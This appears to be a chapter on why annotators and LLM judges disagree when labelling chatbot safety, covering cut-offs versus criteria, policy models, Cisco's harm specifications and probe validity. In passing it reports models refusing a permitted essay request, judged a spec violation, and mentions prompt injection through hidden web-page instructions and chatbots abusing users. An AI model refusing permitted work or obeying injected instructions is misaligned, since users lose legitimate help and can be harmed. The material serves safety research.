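Kappa measures how much people disagree, but the right response depends on why they disagree. Ferrao and colleagues found that most disagreements on their four-point scale were between neighbouring points. You would expect this if people were looking for the same thing but requiring different amounts of it (cut-off differences), rather than looking for different things (criterion differences).

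Annotators who apply different cut-offs to the same criterion produce a different pattern of labels from annotators who use different criteria. Suppose everyone judges whether an activity is a sport by physical effort, and that darts takes the least effort, hiking more, and running the most. A strict person accepts only running, a more lenient one also accepts hiking, and a very lenient one accepts all three. Nobody accepts darts but rejects hiking. With the activities in this order, each person's answers are a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, and people differ only in where they switch. If many people accept darts and reject hiking, different cut-offs for effort can't explain it, and they are probably using another criterion.

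Real answers are noisier than this, so Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, extended the threshold model by letting an item's similarity to the category differ between groups of people:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_g(s_g − c)))

Here s_g is the item's position on the scale that group g uses, c is still the individual's cut-off, and a_g is the group's sharpness. Differences in c within a group are cut-off differences, and differences in s_g between groups are criterion differences. The program estimates group membership, positions and cut-offs together, using only the yes-or-no answers.

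The answers came from 250 first-year psychology students in Leuven, who judged 24 items in each of eight categories. For each category, the researchers fitted the model with one to five groups. Each extra group adds 24 item positions, which gives the model more freedom to fit the data, so they compared the versions using a score that penalises every added parameter. Lower scores are better. For sports, the score was 3531 with one group, 3290 with two and 3413 with three.

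| Category | Groups | Share of students in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | everyone |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% |

Hiking and darts illustrate how the two sports groups differed. The researchers asked other students which attributes applied to each activity, then checked which attributes predicted its position. Physical effort mattered to both groups. One group also gave weight to whether an activity has rules, takes place indoors and is done individually, all of which favour darts. The table below gives the model's estimated positions and the chance that someone with a cut-off of 0 says yes (taking a_g = 1 for simplicity).

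| | Darts: position | Darts: chance of yes | Hiking: position | Hiking: chance of yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules group | 0.38 | 59% | −1.25 | 22% |
| Effort group | −0.95 | 28% | 0.45 | 61% |

A more lenient member of the rules group, with a cut-off of −2, would accept darts 92% of the time and hiking 68% of the time. More lenient members would accept both more often, but would never accept hiking more often than darts.

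These groups mostly agree. Their positions for the 24 sports correlated at 0.91, and even for fish, where the groups differed most, the correlation was 0.73. So people can use different criteria for years without noticing, because the difference affects only a few items.

The results also suggest that the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to its cause. In the Chicago experiments by Hampton and colleagues, people disagreed less about fish and insects than about a set of categories that included furniture. Yet the Leuven students used two sets of criteria for fish and two for insects, but only one for furniture. A fairly high kappa therefore doesn't show that annotators are using the same criteria.

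The groups may not be distinct or stable. Verheyen and Storms acknowledge that their method tends to produce separate groups even if people vary along a continuum. People may also move between criteria. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) had 60 students judge 132 pairs, such as chess and sports, in two sessions. The students often contradicted themselves, and the researchers attributed several of these contradictions to a change of criterion between sessions.

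### The same analysis for harassment

Here are four invented annotators and five invented cases.

| Case | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Finn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily threats to an ex-partner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One message full of slurs to a classmate | yes | yes | no | no |
| One sarcastic insult to a coworker | yes | no | no | no |
| Thirty friendly messages after being told to stop | no | no | yes | yes |
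| Three friendly messages after being told to stop | no | no | yes | no |

Cleo and Dan both judge cases by hostility, and Eva and Finn both judge them by persistence. Cleo and Eva have lower thresholds than Dan and Finn, respectively. Dan and Finn disagree about both the slurs and the thirty messages, in opposite directions, much as the students did about darts and hiking. A team that compared only how often people say yes would miss this and think Dan and Finn were equally strict, because each flags two cases.

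The team could get Cleo and Dan to agree by telling them how hostile a message must be to count as harassment. That would not settle the disagreement between Dan and Finn, who need to know whether hostility or persistence defines harassment. The team might choose one criterion, require both, accept either, or replace "harassment" with two concepts, such as "abusive message" and "unwanted contact".

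With four people and five cases, one mistaken judgment could produce a pattern like this. Verheyen and Storms had 250 people judge the same items, which few annotation projects can afford. A team with three or four annotators can still list the pairs of cases on which they disagree in opposite directions and ask the annotators what they were looking for.

Asking annotators why they disagree can reveal reasons that agreement statistics don't show. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every score and a 90-minute calibration session, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed more about replies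 to people with suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning ADHD, even though mistakes about suicide matter more.

Part of this looks like strictness, since one psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.19 and another's 3.64. On the scale for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. The ratings alone could reflect a very high cut-off, but the psychiatrist explained in an interview that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient psychiatrist used a different criterion and was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

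### Annotator Policy Models

Interviews take time, and people often can't report accurately how they reach a decision. Oesterling and colleagues built concept bottleneck models, which they call Annotator Policy Models, that work from the labels alone. Each model needs many labels from one person, but the method doesn't require many annotators.

Their 483 concepts, or features, come from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot responses. GPT-4o picked out words and phrases relevant to safety, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". A program then marks the features present in each text, about ten on average. The features are meant to be factual, so the list can include "mentions a weapon" but not "dangerous", because the annotator's policy should determine how dangerous a mention of a weapon is.

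For each annotator they then fit a simple model that predicts "safe" unless the features give it a reason not to. One version adds up weights:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and no weight can be negative. For example, suppose b is −3 and an annotator's weights for "weapon" and "instructions" are 2 each. The chance of an unsafe label is 5% for a text with neither feature, 27% for a text with one, and 73% for a text with both. The other version is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if it mentions a weapon and gives instructions", and a text is unsafe if any rule applies. To compare two annotators, you look for the features or rules that only one of them uses.

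The researchers checked the method in three ways, using language models as the annotators:

- **Prediction.** On new BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the weighted models matched five language models' labels 73–82% of the time. The rule lists were about as accurate overall but missed many unsafe labels. The list for Qwen3-4B caught only 47% of the texts that Qwen3-4B had called unsafe.
- **Known differences.** They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when playing "Alice" and drugs as safe when playing "Bob". The features that only Alice's policy model used were all about drugs, and those that only Bob's used were all about weapons.
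- **Edited texts.** They had GPT-4o change unsafe texts just enough to remove the features that a policy model relied on. If the policy model is right about the annotator's reasons, the annotator should now say "safe". The two agreed on most of the edited texts, although GPT-4o sometimes merely added a disclaimer and left the content as it was.

Alice and Bob are an easy test because they differ over whole topics that are already on the feature list. Two people who both care about weapons but disagree about whether weapons in a novel count would be harder to tell apart. The method also can't find a criterion that isn't on the list.

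### Safety ratings in the DICES dataset

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using data from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In that dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most annotation projects have three to five raters per conversation. In the conversations, users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and the raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and other experts checked the label.

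For this dataset, the researchers made a new feature list that included the chatbot's actions, such as asking a follow-up question or changing the subject. They compared each rater's rules with rules they had fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark instead of refusing or correcting it, and still others objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. The experts had called both kinds of reply safe, but the instructions were unclear about both.

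In all of these cases, a rater was more cautious than the experts. In most disagreements between the experts and the crowd, the experts were more cautious. Aroyo and colleagues report that the crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert said unsafe on 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%. So the misunderstandings and ambiguities found using the policy models can't account for most of the disagreement. It would make sense to look for an explanation in rules that appear in the experts' policy but not in the raters'.

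Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups to compare the groups. Among the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with each other most by a standard measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Which group agrees most therefore depends on the measure, for much the same reason that raw agreement and kappa can diverge.

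Oesterling and colleagues fitted a policy model to the majority vote of each demographic group. In one conversation, a chatbot responded warmly to a user who argued that the Earth is flat, then steered the conversation to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters, unlike those with less education, objected to a chatbot that suggested tea for a cough. These are interesting leads, but I wouldn't base a policy on them. The dataset has only 350 conversations, and some groups are small. After Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 careless raters, 13 of the remaining 104 were multiracial. Comparing many pairs of groups will also turn up some differences by chance. The researchers say that the patterns don't show that identity causes anyone's judgement and can't be used to predict what an individual will say.

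### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreements by their source, because each source has its own remedy.

| Source | Example from DICES | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes in doing the task | Rating the user's message instead of the reply | Better instructions, training and quality checks |
| Unclear policy | No rule on whether changing the subject is acceptable | Clarify the policy |
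| Differing values | Groups disagree about how firmly to correct false claims | Deliberate about whose views the policy should reflect |

This classification is separate from the distinction between cut-offs and criteria. People may use different criteria by mistake, as when someone rates the wrong message, or on purpose, as the psychiatrists did. A strict cut-off may come from a vague instruction or from a considered view about risk. A policy model can show that two people follow different rules, but not why.

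Mistakes are the easiest to identify, because the annotator will usually accept the correction. The researchers acknowledge that unclear policy and differing values are much harder to separate. Their example is a policy that asks for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Those words are vague, but anyone who makes them precise has to decide whose idea of freedom or equality to adopt.

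The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers is the same kind of case. Jafari and colleagues see it as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. Yet the scores would probably have been much closer if the scoring guide had said whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI. In that sense the policy was unclear. But adding that rule would have meant siding with one psychiatrist against another, and the overruled psychiatrist would still think the rule was wrong.

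A team can test whether unclear wording explains a disagreement by clarifying the policy and having the same people label the cases again. If they still disagree, the wording wasn't the whole problem. Agreement gives the team a usable label, though the team may have overruled some annotators without persuading them.

### Majority vote or a record of disagreement

Majority vote turns several opinions into the single decision a monitor needs, which is whether to flag a conversation. Voting also reduces random error. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings produces a similar gain. The reliability of a single psychiatrist was 0.269 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the average of all three was 0.525. By the same formula, the average of nine psychiatrists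 would reach about 0.77, which is excellent on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use.

Those calculations assume that people are trying to give the same answer and make different errors. When they use different criteria, a larger panel gives a steadier average, but that average can be one that no criterion supports. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 because it recommends professional help and another gives it a 2 because it never mentions that it is an AI, the average of 3 matches neither standard. The problem is worse for yes-or-no labels, because a new panel can reverse them. Suppose annotators split 51% to 49% over a case because they use different criteria, like the students judging sports. The majority of a random panel of three would side with the larger group only 51.5% of the time, so a second panel would reverse the label about half the time.

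Voting can also erase a minority's view. In the DICES data, most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's policy. Because the rules can only mark a text as unsafe, each addition would make the policy stricter, and the policy could not represent a group that thinks the majority flags too much. This is a serious drawback for a monitor that already raises too many false alarms.

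Keeping the disagreement doesn't solve everything either, because some of it is worthless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, including some who rushed through the task or gave every conversation the same label. The researchers concede that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from error.

I think teams should store every annotator's label, even if they plan to use the majority vote. A team can't recover individual labels from a majority, and it needs them to calculate kappa and to check whether annotators are applying different criteria. It can also use them to train a monitor on the share of annotators who said yes. A majority vote is a reasonable way to settle disagreements caused by careless mistakes, or by different cut-offs if the team is happy with a middling one. When annotators apply different criteria, someone with authority over the policy should choose between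 the criteria or split the concept, because otherwise the label depends on who was on the panel.

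## Writing definitions that settle borderline cases

After a team chooses a criterion, it has to write it down so that judges who took no part in the choice apply it the same way. A long document doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's Model Spec describes in detail how the company's models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three LLM judges the full document and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses.

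Different cut-offs can't explain most of the disagreement. If Claude had simply been stricter than o3, it would have flagged everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6% of the responses, and the two would have agreed on 87.4%. They agreed on only 67.5%, so about one response in ten must have been flagged by o3 and passed by Claude. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same number of responses and still disagreed on 23% of them. Some of this may be noise, since a model can answer differently when asked twice. But different criteria also produce this pattern, as with the students who disagreed about darts and hiking.

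In one disputed case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that would leave out evolution and climate change but still prepare the children for college. The OpenAI model supplied a detailed outline without the two topics. The judge o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false. Claude rejected it because the Model Spec requires factual accuracy, which Claude read as ruling out the omission of two well-established theories. The Model Spec doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate. In another case, Claude accepted an educational example of how banks assess loan applications, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

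Zhang and colleagues made this test hard by generating requests that set two values against each other, and stronger models have since replaced all three judges. But vague rules cause disagreement in ordinary conversations too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. Anthropic had written the rules for choosing the better of two responses, and He and colleagues reworded them as requirements for a single response. It is hard to say whether a corrected spreadsheet formula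 indicates a desire for humanity's benefit, so a definition also has to state when it applies.

### Short definitions in published taxonomies

The published harm taxonomies leave even more borderline cases unsettled. For non-violent crime, OpenAI's moderation service covers advice on how to commit "illicit acts", while Llama Guard 3 lists six kinds of crime, from labour trafficking to hacking. NVIDIA's AEGIS taxonomy covers content that helps people consume regulated substances, including alcohol, so a literal reader would flag a cocktail recipe.

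Berlin and Swanda measured how much such differences matter. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots, using four published taxonomies, their own one-paragraph definition and their full specification. They then compared the resulting labels with each other and with human labels. For non-violent crime, any two sets of labels differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of requests. For hate speech, the range was only 0.3% to 2%, because most of the definitions describe the same thing, attacks on people for a protected characteristic. A team could run this comparison before writing anything, to see whether several short definitions already produce nearly the same labels and leave little for a long one to improve.

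HarmBench sorts requests into seven named categories without stating their boundaries. Several popular testing tools include its requests. Anyone who scores a monitor against these categories therefore relies on unstated decisions about borderline cases.

### From a word to a decision procedure

Berlin and Swanda write a separate specification, called a constitution, for each category. They start by merging the organisation's existing guidance. At Cisco, harassment had a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings kept by human reviewers, and a classification prompt in code. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance is harassment. The team debated each contradiction and recorded one answer.

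The core of the document is a list of required elements, each with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Harassment, for example, requires a real target, which excludes chatbots and hypothetical people, and personal hostility, which excludes criticism and debate. A flowchart puts the elements in order, and a judge who finds one missing doesn't flag the conversation.

| Case | Real target | Personal hostility | Targeting behaviour | Harassment |
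| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb threat with no identifiable victim | no | | | no |
| Harsh review of a senator's voting record (invented) | yes | no | | no |
| Anonymous note of racial slurs to a classmate | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last case shows why the elements alone aren't enough. Targeting behaviour has to be sustained, coordinated or threatening, and a single note may be none of these. The note still counts because Cisco treats slurs as inherently severe. The rest of the document contains many similar rulings on borderline cases. Under one of them, judges should disregard role-play framing when the abuse concerns a real person. Even with this ruling, when a user sent a real person's photo to a "rude bot" and asked for an abusive description, GPT-5.4 dismissed the request as role-play. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the ruling and flagged it.

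Worked examples come next, each with a conversation, its correct labels and the reasoning. Under the prompt, the LLM judge must check its conclusion against them and revise it if one contradicts it. The specification also sets a level of caution, which for harassment is "high", meaning that the judge should flag a conversation only if every element is unambiguously present. The specification thus identifies which features decide the answer, which matters because merely telling people what their labels were for made almost no difference in the Chicago experiments.

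### Using disagreement to find gaps

Nobody can foresee all the rulings a category will need, so Berlin and Swanda look for the missing ones with a loop:

1. LLM judges from different vendors label 200 to 300 sampled conversations using the current specification.
2. An AI agent traces each disagreement to the section that failed to settle it and drafts a correction.
3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the correction.
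4. The judges label the same conversations again, to check that the correction worked and didn't break anything else.

For harassment, the loop produced narrow rulings. A threat quoted in a news report is not harmful content. A user who pastes in a threat and asks the chatbot to improve it has harassing intent. Threats that serve a phishing scheme belong under non-violent crime. Most drafts were right, but a minority conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections, and the person in the third step has to catch these conflicts. That person also settles disputes about values, even when the correction looks like a clarification.

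Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that disagreement points to faults in a text. They studied how five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec, responded to the same requests. A majority of the judges found fault with all five responses for 9.7% of the requests where the responses diverged widely, compared with 0.7% of those where the responses were similar. If five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response. In one such case, complying with a request risked harm, while refusing broke the instruction to assume that users mean well.

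### Results at Cisco

To compare people with models, Berlin and Swanda gave the full specification to both. They then counted the HarmBench requests on which three judges did not all agree about intent. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
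| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The models did much better on non-violent crime, but the harassment figures differ by only two or three requests out of 392. Even the large gap on non-violent crime may come mostly from one ruling, that piracy counts. The human disagreement figure of 301 represents 118 requests, and about 100 requests in the set resemble the question about downloading a copyrighted film, which only one annotator in four flagged. If that annotator was among the three, piracy alone could account for most of the human disagreement, and a short reminder of the ruling might have closed much of the gap.

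The second test used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to compare the full specification with a one-paragraph definition. Berlin and Swanda report that the specification reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. The largest reduction was between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus on harassing intent, where disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. The smallest was between Gemini and Opus on hateful content, where it fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a difference within the margin of error.

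These rates mostly describe easy cases. Berlin and Swanda weighted the harassment results to match Cisco's traffic, so conversations that Cisco's system marked as suspected harassment make up only 8.8 of every 1,000. With the short definition, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 per 1,000, so most of their disagreements must have been about unsuspected cases. The full specification reduced this to 1.0, largely by excluding things like fiction and insults aimed at the chatbot. But if the remaining disagreements were all about suspected cases, the two models still disagreed on about 11% of those (1.0 / 8.8). The specification clearly stopped models from flagging harmless conversations, but it is less certain how much it helped with borderline cases.

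Both authors work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells security products for AI systems. They have not released the specifications, because these contain detailed descriptions and examples of harmful behaviour. Outsiders can build something similar, but they can't repeat the test with the same text or judge whether the rulings are sensible.

### Separating intent from content

Labelling intent and content separately, as Cisco does, can also settle some disputes about context. The two labels have four combinations.

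| Intent | Content | Example | Meaning for the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses | Somebody tried to misuse the system and failed |
| no | yes | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats its abuse | Harmful material came in through a source, a tool or the model |
| yes | yes | A user asks for the defamatory message and the chatbot writes it | A safeguard failed |
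| no | no | A teacher asks how schools deal with bullying | Safe discussion of the topic |

The third row can include cases where no safeguard failed. If the user pastes in a threat and the chatbot refuses to improve it, for example, both labels are positive. An operator therefore also needs to know who introduced the harmful material.

The separation becomes more useful when a model acts as an agent. A web page can contain hidden instructions that turn a harmless request into a harmful action, and a judge with only a single label to assign might blame the user for it. Judges also have to read the whole conversation, because some users work towards a harmful request through a series of innocent ones.

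Both labels still depend on context, however. One user quoted a slur from a song and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. GPT-5.4 marked the slur as hateful content, but Opus didn't, because the specification excludes reports about hate speech. Intent is even harder to judge, because a judge has to infer a state of mind from a transcript. Any definition of deception requires the same inference.

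### Agreement is not accuracy

He and colleagues wrote down the goal of a process like Cisco's as a formula. They measure disagreement about a case by its entropy,

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if five judges are unanimous, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. The best set of rules C is the one that minimises

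max D + λΩ(C)

where max D is the disagreement on the most disputed case, Ω(C) is a penalty for faults such as excessive length, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. In their experiments, an AI system that rewrote rules to reduce D did make verdicts more consistent. But the formula has no term for whether the verdicts are right. The rule "never flag anything" is short, and everyone would apply it identically, so it would score almost perfectly.

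A real specification can fail in the same way, though less severely, and agreement among its readers won't reveal the failure. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 HarmBench cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent. They concluded that the people commonly made two mistakes, treating overlapping categories as exclusive and flagging alarming text without checking for the required elements. Those are mistakes only if the specification is right. When Cisco's first definition of harassment missed requests that all four annotators had flagged, the team changed the definition. To find out whether the specification or the people are wrong, a team needs evidence from outside the specification. It could have people who know the harm well label some cases without seeing the definition, then study the cases where their labels differ from the judge's.

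Models may also agree because they learned similar things in training. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) show how misleading agreement can be when it comes from a single model. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of chatbot responses separately on each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid racism and sexism". They call it a consensus when at least one principle favours a response and none opposes it. They then measured how often various judges' overall preferences went against the consensus. On one dataset, the rate was 28.9% for human annotators, 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3, 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate was so low because it was being compared with its own reading of the principles. The human annotators had never seen the principles, so they weren't disobeying them.

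Berlin and Swanda use models from three vendors to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that models of the same generation may still share biases. Shared habits can even lead models to depart from the text they are given. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all of the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused. Under the Model Spec, models should present any point on a spectrum of opinion, so Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals a violation, although the spec's accuracy requirement arguably supports refusing. Agreement among these models is therefore poor evidence that the spec is clear.

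### The cost of accumulating rulings

Cisco's team turns every disagreement it investigates into a permanent ruling, and its harassment specification has passed 300 lines. Annotators have to apply a document like this for every category in the taxonomy. Berlin and Swanda think people can't keep that much in mind and so fall back on intuition. Small models have a similar problem. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation, often because it matched a harmful keyword without applying the exclusions.

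Rulings can also conflict. A list of 100 has 4,950 pairs, too many to check by hand. The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements on WildChat across all categories and both labels. Berlin and Swanda read a random sample of these and found that in most cases each model had cited a different provision of the same document. In more than 20 of the 191, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. According to Buyl and colleagues, adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but probably creates more conflicts, while narrowing principles reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered.

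The larger problem is weaker human oversight. If only a strong model can apply the full document, people can no longer check its labels by labeling the same cases themselves. They can review the rulings and the cases on which models disagree, but neither will reveal an error that all the models share.

### Open texture

Legal philosophers have long argued that no amount of drafting can remove the need for judgment. H. L. A. Hart, for example, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, argues that Hart's distinction between a settled core of meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases anticipated Rosch's work on typicality.

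In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that lawmakers can't settle everything in advance because they don't know which cases will arise and haven't decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not considered whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. A rigid definition would settle the question anyway, "blindly prejudging" it. Cisco did something similar when its first definition of harassment excluded political criticism and so let through requests to defame politicians.

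The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for a related problem, which he distinguished from vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain the difference. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. "Mother" seemed precise until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. The word relied on the assumption that one woman normally did all three, and nobody could have fixed the definition in advance without foreseeing that this assumption would fail.

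Chatbots have made the meaning of "harassment" unclear in a similar way. At least 15 of Cisco's 191 remaining disagreements involved a chatbot abusing its own user, which the specification's requirement of a target doesn't address. Shapiro and Roberts list three ways to deal with such surprises: decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or invent new terms, such as "gestational mother". Any of these would work for the abusive chatbot, but the word can still have some open texture afterwards.

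Instructions about how to read a rule also have to be interpreted, because, as Hart points out, they are themselves general rules. He et al. gave their judges 12 such instructions, based on the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. One was to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. The instructions generally reduced disagreement, but only a few of them helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Cisco's caution levels have the same weakness, because two models that both read "high" can still resolve a borderline case differently.

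Past rulings help, but somebody has to decide how far each one extends. Cisco's specification treats "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information. When a user asked how people smoke meth, Opus treated the question the same way, but GPT-5.4 flagged it. The two questions have the same form, but meth is a more serious matter. According to Hart, a person in this position has to choose whether the new case is enough like the plain one in the respects that matter. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) presents this as a strength of precedent, because each decision guides later ones but leaves some flexibility.

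Hart also explains when a strict rule is worth writing. Strict rules work well when one feature nearly always outweighs everything else. The rule against killing, for example, needs only a few exceptions. Where many considerations compete, the law uses a looser standard, such as reasonable care, and courts decide what it requires in each case. A strict rule probably suits instructions for making a nerve agent. Harassment is better suited to a looser standard, which may be why its specification keeps growing.

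### Discretion and review

Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to exercise judgment "alignment discretion", and they think annotators currently have too much of it with too little scrutiny. Razeghi (2026) adds in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a label alone doesn't record which principle the annotator overrode or why. A dataset can therefore appear to follow principles that its annotators often overrode.

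Judges have similar freedom under different conditions. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026), a judge who finds that past decisions support several answers chooses among them by considering justice or policy, then gives reasons that later judges can use. Courts also allow appeals and must follow precedent. Caputo and colleagues accept that a vague rule can be a reasonable choice when the future is uncertain, but they consider it riskier in AI training, which has no comparable safeguards.

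A detailed specification transfers discretion from many annotators to a few authors, but it also makes their rulings explicit, so people can contest them in a way that they can't contest an annotator's private habit. Cisco's annotators split three to one against flagging a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The request was hard to classify because the specification covered the glorification of hate but didn't mention genocide denial. Anyone on the team who read the specification could see that gap, propose a rule and argue for it. More generally, Razeghi asks developers to record why one principle overrode another, so that others can trace and criticise the decision.

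This defence works only for people who can read the rulings. Zhang and colleagues could find contradictions in the Model Spec because OpenAI publishes it. If a monitor flags a user's conversation under an unpublished specification, the user can't tell which ruling was applied, let alone argue that it is wrong.

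## Checking what a probe for a concept measures

A probe for harassment learns only from labelled examples, so it may measure harassment itself or something that usually comes with it, and a team can't tell which from a good test result. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why with simple arithmetic. To apply it to harassment, let T be 1 for a harassing conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and let N be 1 if the conversation contains swearing and 0 if it doesn't. One probe scores each conversation T, and another scores it T + 0.5N.

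| Invented conversation | T | N | First probe: T | Second probe: T + 0.5N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats to an ex-partner, full of swearing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Polite daily threats to an ex-partner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A user swears about a broken printer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A user asks for a soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every harassing conversation above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But deleting the swearing from the first conversation and leaving the threats lowers the second probe's score from 1.5 to 1, while the first probe's score stays at 1. Klein uses the term "nuisance attribute" for a property like swearing that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it.

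The second probe's ranking is perfect only while swearing adds less to the score than harassment does. If swearing comes in degrees, and the user with the broken printer swears three times as much as anyone in the test set, that user scores 1.5, above the polite stalker's 1.

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its score measures what it is supposed to measure. A maths exam made up of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading. One way to check for this is to compare pupils who are equally good at maths and see whether the better readers score higher. Klein applies the same idea to probes, whose scores shouldn't depend on the nuisance when the target is held fixed.

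### Equally accurate probes in Klein's experiments

Klein trained probes on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using restaurant reviews, short biographies and product reviews. For each task, Klein fitted 70 standard probes per model, varying the layer they read and the fitting method. In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. For restaurants, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service. Of the reviews that praised the service, 90% also praised the food, and of those that criticised the service, 90% also criticised the food.

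Klein next tested the probes on texts in which only the nuisance had been changed. Crowd workers had already rewritten the food opinions in the restaurant reviews. A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies and made small paraphrases in the product reviews. Klein divided the average change in a probe's score by the gap between the average scores of the two classes. A result of 0 means the edits had no net effect, and 1 means they moved the score as much as a change of class would. The probe with the score T + 0.5N would get 0.5.

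The table gives the range among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

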